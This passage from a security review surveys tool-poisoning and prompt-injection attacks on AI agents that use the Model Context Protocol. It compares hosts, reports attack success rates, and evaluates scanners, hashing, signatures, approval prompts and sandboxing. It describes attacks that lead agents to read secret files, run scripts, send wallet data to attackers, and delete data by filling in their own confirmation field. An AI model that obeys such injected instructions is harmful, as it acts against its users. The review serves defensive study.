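The differences look much larger between finished products, which users choose more often than frameworks. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts, which they call clients, in November 2025. They tried four kinds of tool poisoning on each: reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating a phishing link, and downloading and running a script. All four fully succeeded on Cursor, while on Claude Desktop one partly succeeded and three failed. Across all 28 combinations of host and attack, five attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 16 failed.

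The percentages range from 0% to 100%, but each is based on only four tests. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their results don't establish this, because the hosts did not all use the same model. Cursor ran several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Only Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and each had no full successes and one partial success. Among these three, the host made little difference to the total, although the partial success was on a different attack each time.

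Permissions differed too. Cursor could access the whole file system by default, while Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow could expose sensitive files if the user had granted access during setup. The interface also affected the results, because Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the phishing attack could not create a clickable link with a hidden destination.

In the script attack, Cursor and Cline downloaded and ran the script when the tester explicitly told them to. This shows that they placed few limits on what an agent could run, but it is weaker evidence that a hidden instruction alone would have made them run it.

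Shaikh and Montaruli gave every framework the same models and basic tools, so most of these differences disappeared. A product combines a model with permissions, an interface and the developer's instructions, any of which can stop an attack or help it. A large gap between products is therefore unsurprising, even if the frameworks underneath them pass on poisoned descriptions in much the same way.

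### Newer models and attackers who adapt

The MCP tests mostly used fixed attacks. A real attacker could try an attack on a particular model, see why it failed and rewrite it, which might make it succeed more often. As one sign of this, Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, a system that generates poisoned descriptions automatically and reached an ASR of 84.2% while evading detection.

Shaikh and Montaruli also gave the agent only one user request per run, as did MCPTox. Such a test could miss a server that turns malicious after a few ordinary calls, like the one Fogel described.

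AI companies now publish results against stronger attackers in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results usually concern malicious instructions in outside content, so they are closer to the external-resource attack than to tool poisoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, so 0.21% succeeded, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped two older tests, including one on function calling, because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

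Indirect attacks are still harder to stop than attacks typed directly into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the direct attacks. Both kinds of attack came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the models may do worse against an attacker with different methods.

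Anthropic has reported similar results. It said that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the new model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the earlier system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 against Shaikh and Montaruli's fixed attacks. The agreement between the two tests makes it less likely that Fable 5 had merely learned to recognize published examples.

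A low success rate per attempt can create a substantial risk, because a malicious server's description is in the model's context for every request and may reach many users. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 19%. In practice, attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, whereas independent attempts would have made success almost certain long before then. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, so a result for one way of using a model may not carry over to another.

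## Which defenses have been proposed and tested

Song and colleagues proposed defenses for particular steps of their nine-step request:

- At registration and prompt assembly (steps 2 and 4), a security gateway in the client would intercept malicious instructions before they reach the model.
- At configuration (step 1), trusted hosting platforms and mandatory cryptographic signatures on tool descriptions and code would protect against rug pulls.
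- At the third-party call (step 7), a scanner would inspect outside resources before a tool accesses them.

They also recommended training models to resist prompt injection and setting common standards for aggregator platforms, partly to clarify who is responsible when a listed server does harm. They did not build or test any of these defenses.

The operator of a malicious server could skip the scan at step 7, because the server itself makes the call at that step. The host can only check what comes back at step 8.

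### Scanning descriptions and code

The gateway would need software that distinguishes malicious text from ordinary documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple version that checks tool descriptions when a server registers. It flags instruction-like patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded content, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

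The check for instruction-like patterns would have caught 20 scenarios by itself. The other 25 used different wording or put the malicious text outside the description. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that referred to another tool on the same server, which is normal and useful documentation. At this rate, someone with 50 harmless tools would get three or four false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that scanning is only a partial control.

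Existing scanners also did badly on 120 malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues generated, ten for each of their 12 attack classes. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan found only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions, because it largely ignores the other parts of a server. It also has to launch a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read code and configuration. It reliably found malicious code and launch commands but often missed subtly misleading text. Each of its scans cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes.

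The generator assembled the 120 servers from a small stock of parts, including only five malicious launch commands and seven pieces of malicious start-up code. A scanner that missed one part could therefore miss it in several servers.

### Comparing what a tool does with what it should do

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Connor, a two-stage detector that looks for differences between a tool's stated function and its behavior.

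Before running the server, Connor checks the launch command in the configuration for malicious operations. A language model then reads each tool's description and input schema and separates the tool's stated function from any instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

In the second stage, Connor runs the server in a simulated host, where the agent can also read files, run commands and search the web. A language model writes realistic user requests for each tool. After every step, another model checks whether the agent's actions and a summary of the executed code match the tool's stated function. It also considers earlier steps, so it can recognize a theft when one step reads a password and the next sends it to an outside address. It then allows the behavior, issues a warning or blocks it. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated agent because it was the model most susceptible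 to their attacks. A model that ignored malicious instructions would not reveal what they were for.

They tested Connor and three other scanners on 134 malicious demonstration servers and 130 benign ones. Precision is the share of flagged servers that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious servers that the scanner flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The researchers then ran the scanners on 1,672 other servers from public marketplaces:

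| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marketplace servers flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 94.6% | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 81.8% | 91.0% | 86.2% | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% | 577 | 2 |
| mcp-scan (Invariant Labs) | 60.5% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 212 | 0 |

The three successful scanners found the same two malicious servers, so Connor's main advantage was raising far fewer false alarms. Even so, only 22% of its marketplace alerts were correct, compared with 98.4% on the test dataset. Malicious servers made up half of that dataset but are much rarer in marketplaces.

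One of the two servers had a PDF-reading tool that gave the attacker remote access to the user's computer. The other, which was on npm and Glama, posed as a to-do list. Its results contained instructions for the agent to call a second tool, which searched for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent their contents to the attacker.

The figures imply that Connor caught 111 of the 114 malicious servers that Huang and colleagues built themselves, but it caught only 11 of the 20 from other researchers. Eight of those nine misses were attacks that Connor was not designed to block, such as returning false information, for which it only issues a warning. Song and colleagues' false ETH price would fall into this group.

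mcp-scan's recall of 58.2% is also far above the 3% it achieved on Zhao and colleagues' servers. The attacks were different, and Huang and colleagues counted any alert as a detection. By that standard, mcp-scan also flagged about 51 of the 130 benign servers.

Connor can miss malicious behavior that its test requests don't trigger, such as the delayed change in the server that Fogel described. The marketplace test also included only servers that ran without extra configuration. For both reasons, two in 1,672 is not a reliable estimate of how common malicious servers are.

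### Detecting later changes

A host can detect changes to a tool's description by storing a hash of the original, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Suppose a weather tool's description is "Returns today's weather for a city." The host stores the hash when the user first approves the tool. If the server later sends the same sentence followed by an instruction to read a private file, the new text produces a different hash. The host can then block the tool until the user has reviewed the change.

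Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing both tool descriptions and input schemas to detect changes, but they did not test this. None of the 12 frameworks they examined compares a tool's description with an earlier version. All 12 request the tool list at most once per session, so a framework would have to store the hashes between sessions.

A different hash doesn't show that the change is malicious, because honest developers also edit descriptions, and users may get used to approving the new versions. Hashing also doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, or against poisoned results. A description's hash doesn't cover the server's code, so it would not have exposed the postmark-mcp attack, in which the attacker changed only the code.

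A digital signature can also show who published a description. The publisher signs the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler developed this idea in *ETDI* (2025), short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Their proposed extension of MCP combines verified identities with explicit permissions and tool definitions that cannot change within a version. A publisher has to issue a new version to change a tool, so the client can detect that the user hasn't approved it yet. ETDI builds on OAuth, a common standard for giving an application limited access to an account.

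Signatures would make it harder to impersonate a trusted publisher or take over an abandoned repository, because the attacker would lack the key. They would not stop a publisher who turns malicious, since that publisher can sign the harmful version too. Song and colleagues suggest also signing the code, which would reveal tampering with a local package. But users of a remote server would still have no easy way to check which code its operator is running.

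### Asking the user

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source projects: 25 host applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building agents). By default, 16 of the applications and all 16 SDKs had no approval step for an ordinary MCP tool call. Seven applications asked the user before such calls. Of the remaining two, one used labels supplied by the server to decide whether to ask, and the other let a language model decide.

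Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub for *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. Only 37.2% could block a tool call until the user approved it, while 90.8% kept some kind of log, which can help someone investigate an attack afterwards but doesn't prevent the harm.

The best-known commercial hosts seem to do better. Yao and colleagues paired the 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools, which can, for example, delete data or move money. In 60.7% of the pairs, no human had to approve the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%, about what it would be if all seven always required approval. However, the researchers assessed these seven from documentation rather than source code.

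They calculate that the 60.7% would fall to 5.4% if hosts asked about every tool that its server had not labeled read-only or non-destructive. But this assumes honest servers, and a malicious server can label a dangerous tool as harmless. Hosts would also ask many more unnecessary questions, which would probably worsen approval fatigue. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the host asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

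Some servers instead require a confirmation setting in the tool call, but the model can fill this in itself, so approval has to come from outside the model. In one test, Yao and colleagues used a tool's result to instruct models to delete an extra note. Even when the injected instruction didn't mention the confirmation setting, 127 of the models' 169 attempts to delete the note succeeded.

When hosts do ask users to approve a tool call, users may not see the important part. Huang and colleagues, who compared seven hosts, found that Claude Desktop and Cline show all of a tool call's inputs, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values.

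### Isolating the server

Approving tool calls comes too late to stop malicious code that runs when a server launches, and Zhao and colleagues note that most hosts relaunch installed servers every time the host opens, without asking again. Better models don't stop this code either. Huang and colleagues tested the attacks they had built for Connor, and those that put malicious code directly in the server or its configuration succeeded every time, in all seven combinations of host and model.

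Isolation limits what a malicious server can do. A user can run the server in a sandbox, or under an account with few permissions, so that it can reach only the files and network addresses it needs. For example, a weather server needs to contact a weather service but does not need to read private files. If its access to those files is blocked, any malware it contains will find little to steal.

A server's developer can undermine sandboxing by supplying configuration text that gives the server access to the whole disk. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that hosts check configurations and refuse to launch servers with excessive permissions.

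Isolation can't remove access that a server needs for its job. The postmark-mcp server had to send emails, so it could have added its hidden recipient from inside a sandbox. Isolation also doesn't stop a puppet attack, because a trusted server carries out the harmful action.

### Who is responsible

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all of them:

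- The maintainers of the MCP SDK replied that the protection against rug pulls is for the host to review tool calls, since the attacker controls any notice that a tool has changed.
- LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it, and is the wrong place for validation. It closed a second report, about skipped checks on tool inputs, because the library was working as intended.
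- Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
- deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, replied that users should vet third-party servers as they would any other outside service. It promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

These replies are partly reasonable. A library that removed suspicious text could break legitimate servers, as the scanner's false alarms suggest. Users also have to decide whom to trust when they install ordinary software, and a framework can't make that decision for them.

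But the replies rely on approval prompts, which most hosts and SDKs lack by default, and on vetting by users, who did it poorly in Song and colleagues' study. Shaikh and Montaruli call this an "accountability vacuum", which may be too strong for the ecosystem as a whole, because all five reports were about frameworks or an SDK. Some finished applications ask for approval, and some companies train their models to resist attacks.

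### The protocol and official guidance

Authentication can establish who is connecting to a server and who operates it, but it doesn't show that the operator is honest. Stronger authentication therefore offers little protection against a malicious server that a user has chosen to install.

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 still leaves the main protections against malicious servers to host developers. Yao and colleagues, who draw on this revision and one from June 2025, report that the specification recommends that applications show confirmation prompts but does not enforce this. Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to let clients store hashes of descriptions and reject changes. They also suggest labeling each piece of text as a description or an instruction. Labels alone would help little, because a malicious server could mislabel its own text.

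OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included tool poisoning as MCP03 in its 2025 list for MCP. This gives security teams a shared name for the attack and a reason to check for it. Shaikh and Montaruli say the entry covers malicious text in input schemas, which a scanner that reads only the main description would miss. In 2026, the US National Security Agency published guidance titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, which Shaikh and Montaruli describe as a deployment warning.

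Both documents are advice and don't change what a host does by default. Both were already available in July 2026, when Shaikh and Montaruli still found no framework with an intentional defense.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Shaikh and Montaruli argue that a model cannot distinguish a user's instruction from an identical one in a tool description without outside information about where each came from. MCP does not provide this information. They cite *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), in which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue on theoretical grounds that agents exposed to indirect prompt injection cannot be completely secure.

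Such a result would rule out a perfect defense, but it wouldn't determine how often attacks succeed. The most resistant models now withstand nearly all the attacks in some tests, so training is worthwhile even if it never eliminates the problem. However, Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider guarantees this resistance in its contracts, and that any update could change it.

The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to limit what the agent can then do. Debenedetti and colleagues do this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2026) with CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent may do with untrusted data. In Song and colleagues' ETH example, software outside the model could require the destination address to come from the user's request. It would then block the transfer even if a puppet attack persuaded the model to use the attacker's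 address.

Such rules make agents less flexible. This one would block a legitimate request to pay the address on an invoice, unless the user confirmed the address separately. Rules about actions also can't prevent every kind of harm. If a poisoned description makes the model report a false ETH price, the agent breaks no rule, but the user may still lose money by relying on that price.
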